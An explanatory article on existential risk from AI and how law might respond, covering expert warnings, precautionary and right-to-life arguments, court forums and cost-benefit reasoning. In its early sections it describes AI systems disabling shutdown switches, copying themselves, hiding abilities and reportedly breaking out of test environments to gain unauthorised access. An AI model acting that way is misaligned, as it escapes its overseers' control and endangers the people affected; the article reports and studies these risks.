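# Existential risk from AI and the law: expert warnings, present rules and treaty proposals

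## What existential risk from AI is, who warns of it and what law can do

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. Computer scientists have raised this possibility since the 1950s. It became a matter of public policy in 2023, when the heads of several leading AI companies acknowledged it in writing. In September 2026, senior researchers at one of those companies said publicly that the technology might kill everyone. Governments now have to decide whether the law should respond to such a danger before it materialises, whether present rules address it, and what an international agreement to reduce it would contain.

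In *Existential Risks* (2002) the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as the danger of an event that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If the event happens, it is an existential catastrophe. People could survive such a catastrophe, for example a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Bostrom does not count a world war fought with conventional weapons, because the survivors could rebuild. He also judges risk by what people know when they make a decision. Before the first atomic explosion there was some concern that it would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because decisions have to rest on the best estimate available at the time.

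Much of the legal argument depends on tail risk, meaning an outcome thought improbable but so harmful that it can dominate a decision. Homeowners, for example, buy fire insurance because a fire could ruin them, even though one is unlikely in any given year. Insurance can replace a house, but no one would survive an extinction to be compensated, so only prevention would help. Some researchers, however, put the chance of an AI catastrophe above one in ten, which would be too likely to count as a tail risk.

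### Routes to catastrophe

The route to catastrophe that gets the most attention is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) separate two problems behind it in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. The alignment problem is how to make a system pursue the goals its makers intended, and the control problem is how to keep the power to overrule a system more intelligent than its overseers. In their account, disaster requires both failures at once, because people can still fix a misaligned system they control, and an aligned system behaves well even if people can't overrule it.

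Neither failure requires malice. In Bostrom's 2002 example, the makers of a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work) ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns the matter of the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked. Such stories rest on the argument that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged, becomes more capable and gathers resources. A harmless instruction can therefore put a very capable system in conflict with the people around it.

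Druzin and colleagues give several reasons why switching off a dangerous AI system might fail. A system able to reason about its own situation could work out that shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal, and disable the switch in advance. It could spread copies of itself across the internet, leaving no single machine to unplug. If power grids and financial markets had come to depend on it, the shutdown itself might do intolerable damage. It might also hide its abilities until it was too late to intervene. These scenarios assume abilities well beyond a chatbot's, and Druzin and colleagues concede that they may never happen. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has objected that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless someone programs one in. His objection does not address the argument that self-preservation follows from having any goal at all.

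There is some evidence from real systems. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Both companies then paused some evaluations and added monitoring. Containment had failed, but people could still correct the systems afterwards, and it is losing the ability to correct them that would be catastrophic.

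Bostrom observes that societies learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters such as Chernobyl by trial and error. Each kind of disaster happened many times, and the survivors adjusted. An existential catastrophe might allow no second attempt, because extinction leaves no survivors and a permanent loss of control removes the means of adjusting. Speed could make matters worse by leaving no time to notice mistakes. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines builds a still better one, and so on. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that this process might instead slow down as each improvement becomes harder to find.

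Deliberate misuse requires no failure of control, because the system does what a malicious person asks. The standard worry is an engineered virus. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones, then published the work in the open literature. AI could enable people without the necessary training to do such work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists biological and chemical risks under malicious use. A pathogen that killed millions would be horrific but still fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues worry more generally about access to AI. Nuclear weapons require rare knowledge and a manufacturing process that governments can monitor, while AI is code that anyone with enough computing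 power can run.

Conflict and competitive pressure are dangerous mainly because they make the other dangers more likely. Suppose two developers would both be safer if both slowed down. Both will still race, because each wins the market if its rival slows and avoids being left behind if its rival races. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the same logic applies to states, which also compete for military advantage. Bostrom, writing about nanotechnology, distinguished the incentive each side may have to keep building up its arsenal from the incentive it may have to strike first, which could start a war that is itself an existential catastrophe.

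### The warnings, from 1951 to 2026

Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, told BBC listeners in May 1951 that the danger of machines surpassing humanity was "remote but not astronomically remote". In another talk that year, he said that we should expect the machines "to take control" at some stage. Turing championed machine intelligence and did not call for measures to prevent this. He spoke with enough irony that historians still disagree about how to take his remarks.

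*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, was the first warning to include a legal programme. Published on 22 March, it called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits and liability for harm. The letter has more than 31,000 signatures, but no pause followed.

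Elon Musk was the most awkward signatory. Verdict reported that, according to Nevada business records, he had incorporated a company called X.AI on 9 March, thirteen days before the letter appeared. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, told Fortune (2023) that it looked odd to sign a call for a six-month pause "while you're trying to accelerate your own effort". Hoffman also had a commercial interest, as a founder of the AI company Inflection.

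Executives of the major AI companies had not signed the pause letter, but they did sign the Statement on AI Risk of 30 May 2023, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI. Leaders of Meta did not sign. The statement contains no enforceable demand, which probably helps explain why so many people with different interests signed it.

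Sceptics suspected commercial motives behind the warnings. Brian Merchant, a columnist quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023), argued that apocalyptic talk about AI's power doubles as marketing for someone in Altman's position. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz saw a possible link to the executives' calls for regulation, recalling that social media companies had asked for rules and then gained a say in how legislators wrote them. This suspicion fits the executives better than it fits Hinton, who had left Google that year to speak freely.

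The Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, together with the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 50,000 people soon signed, according to the Center for AI Safety. Few of the famous signatories had an AI product to sell, but many had no special knowledge of the technology, so their signatures are better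 evidence of how far the worry has spread than of how likely the danger is.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the accusation was narrower than the headlines suggested. Coxon said the companies' safety work cannot withstand the competitive pressure around it, but did not call that work fake. Coxon also objected to private companies deciding alone whether to build such systems, and urged other researchers to consider demanding "different conditions" instead of carrying on because the work would happen anyway.

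Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The estimate is about future systems, and Hubinger described the risk from existing models as low. Samuel Marks, a colleague, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

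Marketing looks like a weak explanation for these warnings. Critics said, as in 2023, that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract rules that suit large incumbents, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. But Coxon had left Anthropic two months before any of the company's equity would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, while keeping a stake in OpenAI. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, but telling prospective investors that the company has no plan for its central technical problem is poor advertising. The warnings therefore seem sincere, though that does not make a personal estimate of 10% accurate.

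The three were not alone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, notes that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had backed binding rules on the pace of development. Fortune (2026) reported that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries that same week to put "cast-iron guarantees" in place.

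### What kinds of law are available

A call for guarantees does not specify what form they should take. The instruments under discussion differ mainly in when they take effect and who has to prove what.

- A voluntary commitment is a promise that no court will enforce. The White House has a review framework of this type, under which companies can give the federal government up to 30 days of early access to new models, according to Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. Such promises are quick to make, and a company under pressure can drop them.

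- A disclosure duty forces a company to tell regulators or the public what it knows. US securities law already does this for investors: in its September 2026 prospectus Anthropic acknowledged that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Having said so, a company may carry on as before.

- A licence reverses the burden of proof. The activity is unlawful until the developer satisfies an authority that it is safe enough, which is how most countries treat new medicines.

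- A prohibition forbids the activity outright, or until some condition holds. In practice a conditional ban can come close to a licence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the 2025 statement, described it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures".

- Liability makes whoever caused harm pay for it afterwards. The prospect of paying can make a company careful in advance, but only for harms small enough that the company, the victims and the courts all survive them. For extinction the threat is empty.

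- A treaty binds states to one another, and each then has to impose the agreed rules on its own companies. It is the one instrument aimed directly at the prisoner's dilemma between countries. It binds only the governments that join, and they will want verification, meaning some way to check that the others comply.

Druzin and colleagues argue that there is a gap between these tools and the danger. The warnings concern human extinction, while legislators wrote most existing rules for ordinary harms such as unsafe products, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The gap is only partial. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that human overseers of high-risk systems be able to halt them with a stop button or something similar, though this would help in the extreme case only if the button still worked.

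## The legal argument that states must already act: precaution and the right to life

Debates about AI law usually take for granted that governments may legislate against extinction or leave it alone, as they see fit. Druzin and colleagues, writing in the Michigan Journal of International Law, disagree. In their view international law already obliges every state to regulate AI because of the chance that it will cause human extinction, and the duty exists without any new treaty. They leave open what the regulation should contain. The argument runs as follows:

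1. Expert alarm about AI meets the test of "serious or irreversible damage" that triggers the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against such harm.
2. The principle applies beyond environmental law, where it began.
3. It obliges states to act and does not merely permit them to. The link is due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable measures to prevent harm, including harm by private parties.
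4. The right to life turns this into a duty to regulate, and human rights bodies give people somewhere to complain when a state fails.

Judges and scholars disagree about most of these claims. The claim that precaution applies beyond the environment has the least support, though the conclusion may hold without it.

### From expert alarm to a legal threat

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to put off cost-effective steps to protect the environment when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues admit that AI is a hard case because scientists disagree about whether there is a threat at all. With some other dangers, scientists agree that the risk exists, or that it might exist but they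 can't say how likely it is. Druzin and colleagues think precaution covers AI too. They compare the situation to the climate negotiations of 1991, when the science was less settled than it is now. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, told delegates then that small islands could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

Extinction would be serious and irreversible, but it is hard to say how much evidence turns a speculation into a threat. The precautionary principle must require some minimum, or anyone could trigger it by imagining a disaster.

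The most useful standard comes from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In 2011 its Seabed Disputes Chamber advised on the duties of governments that sponsor private companies to mine the deep seabed. Their position is somewhat like that of a government with an AI developer on its territory. The judges held that due diligence requires a state to act even when the scientific evidence is insufficient, provided there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

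AI probably meets that standard. The heads of the leading AI companies have signed a warning about extinction, and models have broken out of test environments. In September 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on misalignment and the risk of losing human control, according to *Library Backgrounder Artificial Intelligence*, a reading list from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC). A government could hardly claim it had no indication. Still, a contained break-out is better evidence that control can fail than that the failure could kill everyone, and a sceptical judge might ask for indications of that particular harm. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed the dangers that California's failed 2024 AI safety bill was meant to address as "speculative fiction".

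### Precaution outside environmental law

Principle 15 is about the environment, and an AI catastrophe need not begin as an environmental one. Druzin and colleagues reply that states have already applied precaution more widely, including in treaties on chemicals and biotechnology. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement also lets members restrict food imports provisionally when the evidence is incomplete, and the European Union's General Court treats precaution as a general principle that also protects health and consumer safety. Druzin and colleagues add that environmental law was always partly about people. The Rio Declaration places human beings at its centre, and its 1972 predecessor, the Stockholm Declaration, connected a healthy environment with the right to life.

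Druzin and colleagues themselves cite most of the strong authority on the other side. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that, in general international law, the precautionary principle "is restricted to the environment". In 2006 a WTO panel heard a complaint about Europe's slow approval of genetically modified crops. It found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary rule, and that the legal debate was still going on. The WTO's Appellate Body had said in 1998 that the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. Even the seabed chamber saw only a trend towards making it customary law.

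The treaties on chemicals and biotechnology do not settle the matter either, because they bind only the states that joined them and only on the subjects they cover. If anything, they suggest that states extend precaution deliberately, one field at a time, and states have barely begun to do so for AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI comes closest to such a step, since its parties must assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban.

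An older rule may serve better. It forbids a state to knowingly let people use its territory to injure other states. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, applied this rule against Albania in 1949 after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, a case that did not concern the environment. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles on preventing harm across borders. The *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001) define harm as harm to "persons, property or the environment". They also count a low probability of disastrous harm, or tail risk, as a risk that states must address. The articles never became a treaty, and they cover only harm through physical consequences, which would include human extinction.

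*Governing AI Agents Globally*, published in Just Security by writers from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from industry and civil society, starts from due diligence rather than precaution. It argues that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow people to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. "Arguably" is about right, because no court has said so, but extending due diligence from mines and factories to software is a smaller step than turning environmental precaution into a general principle covering every existential risk.

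### A duty, a burden of proof or a shield

Even if precaution applies, it might only permit governments to act rather than require them to. The best authority for a duty is the seabed chamber's opinion, which made precaution part of due diligence, and due diligence is compulsory. Trouwborst also holds that states must act against serious environmental threats even when the science is uncertain. The European Court of Human Rights relied on precaution in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), which concerned people living near a gold works that used cyanide. It held that Romania had violated their right to private and family life by failing to assess the danger seriously and inform the public. EU judges went further in a case about electronic cigarettes, holding that authorities must act once they know of serious scientific information about a potential risk from a new product.

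These precedents concern dangers with a known mechanism. The effects of cyanide are well understood, and the gold works had already spilled it into rivers in 2000. A court would have to go further to rule against a government for ignoring the risk from an AI system that does not exist yet.

A stronger version of the principle reverses the burden of proof, as a licence does, so that a product's maker has to show that it is safe. Druzin and colleagues favour this version for AI and conclude that states should not let AI products onto the market until their potential adverse effects, including any existential threat, "are fully understood". They draw on the UN General Assembly's 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which activities with poorly understood effects should not proceed, and on a 1992 treaty that required states wanting to dump radioactive waste in the north-east Atlantic to report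 studies showing it would do no harm. They also cite a dissent by the ICJ judge Christopher Weeramantry in a 1995 case about French nuclear tests. Weeramantry reasoned that the party creating a danger often holds most of the information about it, which is certainly true of AI companies.

The strong version is not the law today, and Druzin and colleagues concede that it lacks sufficient international support. The ICJ rejected it in 2010, in Argentina's case against Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river. The court accepted that precaution might help interpret the treaty between the two countries, but held that it did not reverse the burden of proof. The standard would also be extremely hard to meet, because nobody fully understands the effects of a general-purpose technology before using it. A rule that applies only when a system is offered for sale would come too late for some of the danger,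 because the system could escape during testing.

The weak version of precaution only helps a state defend rules it has chosen to adopt. For example, a government might ban a foreign AI model on the advice of a minority of scientists, and the developer's home state might complain that the ban is an unlawful barrier to trade. In 2001, when Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos, WTO judges accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. The Court of Justice of the European Union likewise lets authorities protect health before a risk is fully apparent.

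Precaution is a limited legal defence. The WTO judges ruled against Europe in the 1998 case about hormone-treated beef, saying that precaution did not excuse them from applying the trade agreement as written. Still, the weak version of the principle already has solid support, and a government could rely on it now. It does not help citizens whose government prefers to do nothing.

### What the International Court of Justice said in 2025

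The ICJ addressed prevention, due diligence and precaution together in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. The United Nations General Assembly had asked what international law obliges states to do to protect the climate system. The judges found that states must prevent significant harm to the environment and cooperate to protect it. Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025) explains that both duties belong to customary law, which arises from the general practice of states, so they bind every country whether or not it has joined the climate treaties.

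A state must try to prevent harm, but it does not have to succeed. It must "employ all means reasonably available", a phrase quoted in a commentary from the University of Auckland, and for climate change the standard is "stringent". The judges said that a state needs legislation and working enforcement that cover private companies as well as public bodies. It must also seek out the relevant science, assess risks in advance and, where necessary, warn and consult other countries. Richer and better-organised states must do more.

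The court's treatment of precaution partly supports Druzin and colleagues' argument. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, notes that the judges adopted the seabed chamber's test of "plausible indications" and agreed that precaution is an integral part of due diligence. That makes it much harder to argue that precaution only permits action and never requires it. However, the judges listed precaution among the principles that guide the interpretation of other rules, not as a freestanding obligation, and did not extend it beyond the environment.

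Scholars have done little to apply the ICJ's climate opinion to AI. Druzin and colleagues rely instead on a 2024 climate opinion from the law of the sea tribunal, and the Partnership on AI writers do not cite the ICJ's either. Some of its reasoning would transfer well. The judges measured risk by combining a harm's probability with its severity, which for extinction is as high as it can be, and said that the standard of care rises with both. The United States and China would face the highest expectations because they have the most capable AI industries and ample means to supervise them. Responsibility might even be easier to assign than for climate change, since every country emits greenhouse gases but only a few have developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

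The scientific case for a stringent standard is weaker for AI than for climate change. The court called the climate standard stringent because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports governments approve, had established the danger beyond dispute. Researchers have no comparable consensus on AI, and the UN's AI panel issued its preliminary report only in June 2026. A court would therefore be more likely to apply ordinary due diligence. That might require a government to study the risk, supervise its developers and share what it learns, which is much less than halting development. A government that already tests the most capable models would have a respectable defence, although Druzin and colleagues say that present rules fail because they do not address extinction.

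Timing is a further obstacle. In 2007, in a case between Bosnia and Serbia, the ICJ held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if a genocide takes place. If judges treated the duty to prevent an AI catastrophe the same way, nobody would be left to bring a case. But a state can breach some parts of due diligence before any harm occurs. In 2015 the court found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along a river without first assessing its environmental effects, although Nicaragua had not proved significant damage. On the same reasoning, a state that never assessed the risk from its AI developers could be in breach before any catastrophe occurred.

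### The right to life as a duty to regulate

Human rights law deals with the timing problem more directly. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wrote in its General Comment 36 of 2018 that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. The right also protects people against any threat to their lives, not just environmental ones, so Trouwborst's objection has much less force here.

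Druzin and colleagues begin with the duty not to kill. A state may not take life arbitrarily, which means without a legal basis, out of proportion to its aim or when less harmful means would do. No aim could make the extinction of humanity proportionate. They infer that designers must build respect for life into AI systems. If that proves technically impossible, states have to ask whether their AI programmes are compatible with the right to life. But this duty binds only states and their agents, so it would cover a military laboratory but not OpenAI or Google. The UN's 2011 principles on business and human rights address companies but create no legal obligation.

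The argument therefore depends on the state's duty to protect people from others, which also covers dangers that do not come from human beings. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to life after mudslides struck a town whose defences the authorities had left in disrepair. The Human Rights Committee includes disease and industrial accidents among the threats that states must address. An AI system that has escaped its makers' control fits easily among these threats.

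Courts differ more over how certain and how close the danger must be. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), about a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil and killed the boy's father, the European Court asked whether the police knew or should have known of "a real and immediate risk" to particular people. A year earlier, it rejected a complaint by Swiss residents about a new licence for a nearby nuclear power station because they had not shown that the danger to them was specific, grave and imminent. Anyone who complained to a court about the risk of extinction from AI would struggle to meet either test.

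Druzin and colleagues answer that these formulas suit threats to identified individuals, and that a looser one applies to dangers facing society as a whole. The Human Rights Committee requires states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", whether or not they are imminent. It has endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental degradation, as did the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in 2017. Yuval Shany, the lead author of General Comment 36, told the committee that states have to deal with causes, because waiting until the last minute would be too late. The European Court has imposed duties on states over inherently dangerous activities in their territory, such as operating a rubbish tip or a reservoir near people's homes.

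Two of these cases give the argument only limited support. The rubbish-tip case, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), followed a methane explosion that killed 39 people in Istanbul, two years after experts had warned the authorities of that danger. It is good authority that a state may not ignore an expert warning, but weaker authority on uncertain threats, since the chemistry of methane was never in doubt. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Human Rights Committee considered whether rising seas would make the Torres Strait Islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. Druzin and colleagues rightly cite the case to show that the committee looks beyond imminent threats. The committee found violations of the islanders' rights to family life and culture, but a majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands. A government could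 likewise defend itself over AI by arguing that it still has time to act.

It would have more trouble denying that the danger was foreseeable. In its 2023 plan for AI research, the White House acknowledged "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

If the duty applies, states must regulate "the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of the dangerous activity and compel those who carry it out to protect the public, though the European Court gives governments considerable freedom to choose how. Druzin and colleagues add a duty to investigate and prosecute when an AI system kills people on a smaller scale. They argue that developers' responsibility for the outcome should increase if they go ahead with a system knowing that they cannot predict its effects.

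*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues even more confidently that protection by the state from catastrophic AI harm is already a right under international law. It bases this partly on the Genocide Convention, from which no state may depart. That treaty fits most of the scenarios poorly, because genocide requires an intention to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Someone who released an engineered virus might have that intention, but engineers who lost control of their own system would not.

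### Who could sue, and what they could win

Druzin and colleagues turn to human rights law partly for practical reasons. It has permanent courts and committees, while there might be no tribunal with jurisdiction over a claim based on precaution alone. However, almost none of these bodies can hear claims against the two countries that matter most.

| Forum | Who can start a case | United States | China |
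|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ, lawsuit | A state | Withdrew its general consent in the 1980s | Gives no general consent |
| ICJ, advisory opinion | The UN General Assembly and certain other UN bodies | Consent not needed | Consent not needed |
| Human Rights Committee, individual complaint | A victim | Has not accepted the procedure | Has signed but not ratified the covenant |
| Human Rights Committee, complaint by a state | A state that accepts the procedure | Accepts it | Has not ratified the covenant |
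| European Court of Human Rights | Individuals, some associations, states | Not a member | Not a member |

The only procedure available for a complaint against the United States is one that states have almost never used. It ends in a report and an attempt at conciliation, and the committee cannot impose penalties. The United States also maintains that the covenant protects only people on its own territory. The committee disagrees, and extends the right to life to people abroad whom a state's activities affect directly and foreseeably. In 2025 the ICJ said it did not need to decide exactly how far such treaties reach. American courts would be no more likely to help, because the Senate declared on ratifying the covenant in 1992 that its rights are not directly enforceable there. The Genocide Convention has a clause that sends disputes to the ICJ, but both countries opted out of it.

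A case against a European government is more realistic. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights allowed an association of older Swiss women to sue over climate policy, and found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. It rejected the claims of four individual members because they were not sufficiently affected as individuals. Extinction would affect everyone alike, so an AI case would probably also need an association to bring it. On the same day the court refused to hear a case that young people from Portugal had brought against 32 other countries over emissions. Druzin and colleagues prefer the Inter-American Court's view that a state can be held responsible for serious harm its activities cause abroad. But no one can sue the United States in that court, because the country has never accepted the court's jurisdiction.

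National courts can do more. In the 2019 *Urgenda* case, the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the right to life, among other rights, when it ordered the government to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. It let the government decide how. The judges could set a figure because climate scientists and governments had already worked one out. Courts would have no agreed figure for AI, so they would more likely order the government to carry out a risk assessment or design a licensing law.

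International judges have been more reluctant to intervene. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The tribunal declined, but ordered the two governments to exchange information about the risks and consult on how to deal with them. A similar order for the United States and China would be worth having, though it would still leave both free to build whatever AI systems they liked.

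Winning a case would not guarantee compliance either. A judgment of the ICJ binds the parties, but the Security Council has to enforce it, and the United States and China each have a veto there. After the court ruled against the United States in 1986 for supporting rebels in Nicaragua, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. China rejected a 2016 arbitration ruling on its claims in the South China Sea. The Partnership on AI paper also points out that an AI agent's actions are not automatically attributed to a state, and that states are usually responsible only for harm they could foresee.

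An advisory opinion avoids the problem of consent, since neither country can veto a request from the General Assembly. The climate opinion is non-binding, as China Daily and most of the press reported, but the duties that the judges identified already bind states. Hunter, Salzman and Zaelke (2025) make this point in the heading of the opening chapter of *Supplement on the Climate Change Advisory Opinions*. National judges can cite such an opinion, and weaker countries can use it in negotiations with stronger ones. For people who accept Druzin and colleagues' argument, this is probably the most promising route. However, the judges might answer that precaution does not extend to AI, or that the evidence is too thin, and governments that prefer not to regulate could then cite the court's opinion in their defence. The process would also be slow, since the court took almost 28 months to answer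 the General Assembly's question about the climate.

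## The economic argument that a small chance of extinction justifies costly rules

A government with no legal duty to act might still find that acting is worth the cost. Regulators routinely make such decisions by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million has an expected cost of $1,000. The economic argument about AI applies this method to the small chance of extinction.

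### Pricing a small risk of death

To compare lives with money, regulators use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will spend to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate it from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, or from what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, rather than by asking people what their own lives are worth. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025, so $13 million is an ordinary figure for American safety rules.

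If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, spread evenly over ten years, the risk is 0.1% a year. A policy that cuts this risk by a tenth reduces each person's annual chance of dying by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. If each death prevented is valued at $13 million, the policy is worth $1,300 per person per year, or about $440 billion a year for 340 million Americans. If the risk is a hundred times smaller, the policy is worth only $13 per person per year, or $4.4 billion a year in total.

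| Extinction risk over ten years | Share the policy removes | Value of a life | Worth per person per year | Worth to the US per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One tenth | $13 million | $1,300 | $440 billion |
| 0.01% | One tenth | $13 million | $13 | $4.4 billion |
| 10% | One tenth | $13 million | $13,000 | $4.4 trillion |
| 1% | One hundredth | $13 million | $130 | $44 billion |
| 1% | One tenth | $7 million | $700 | $240 billion |

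Doubling any of these inputs doubles the answer, but the answer depends mostly on the two with the least evidence, which are the extinction risk and the share of it that a policy would remove. The transport department's range for the value of a life in 2021 was about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Estimates of the extinction risk differ far more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists guesses from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to above 95% (the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky). The share that a policy would remove is also a guess, and it could be zero.

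The $440 billion is also a ceiling on the policy's total cost, including any growth and inventions the policy prevents. The figure doesn't show which policy to choose.

### When nobody knows the probability

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, applied this kind of reasoning to extinction in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Because the probability of a disaster is often unknown, Posner suggested working backwards from spending. Dividing what society spends on preventing a disaster by what the disaster would cost gives the probability that the spending implies. At $13 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth about $4,400 trillion. Shulman and Thornley put spending on preventing an AI catastrophe at under $100 million a year, based on an estimate for 2020. That budget would have been sensible only if the annual risk it could remove was about 1 in 44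 million.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw the review of federal regulations under President Obama, also favours weighing costs against benefits. He argues that the precautionary principle, read strictly, forbids everything, because every option carries some risk of serious harm. Blocking nuclear power, for example, can mean burning more coal. A ban on advanced AI might prevent a catastrophe but also prevent the discovery of a cure for a disease. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they ignore some of the risks.

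He makes an exception for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. Regulators may then use the maximin rule, which selects the option with the least bad worst outcome, provided they also consider what the precaution costs. Extinction from AI plausibly fits this exception. But maximin favours restraint only if restraint has the milder worst case, and not everyone thinks it does. A less careful rival might build the same system first, or a pandemic might arrive that only advanced AI could have stopped.

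The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, reached a more extreme conclusion. His result is about fat-tailed risks, in which the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. Human height has thin tails, since nobody is four metres tall, while damage from wars has fat ones. Weitzman's argument is that ignorance itself fattens the tail:

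1. Let Y be the growth of consumption between now and the distant future, on a logarithmic scale, and let η measure how averse people are to risk. What they would give up today for one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is proportional to the average of e^(−ηY). This term becomes enormous when Y is very negative, because a little extra is precious to people who have almost nothing.
2. If Y follows a bell curve of known width, the average is finite. Worse disasters become improbable faster than they become important.
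3. In reality nobody knows the width. People have to infer it from a limited number of observations, few of which are disasters. Allowing for this replaces the bell curve with a Student's t distribution, whose tail shrinks much more slowly.
4. The term e^(−ηY) now grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the average is infinite.

Taken literally, this means that society should give up almost anything to make the future slightly safer. Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, objected that the result holds only "under limited conditions" about uncertainty and risk aversion. The mathematics requires the harm to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the end of civilisation is a huge but finite loss, the average loss is finite too. Weitzman had himself proposed capping the loss, and pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on where one sets the cap.

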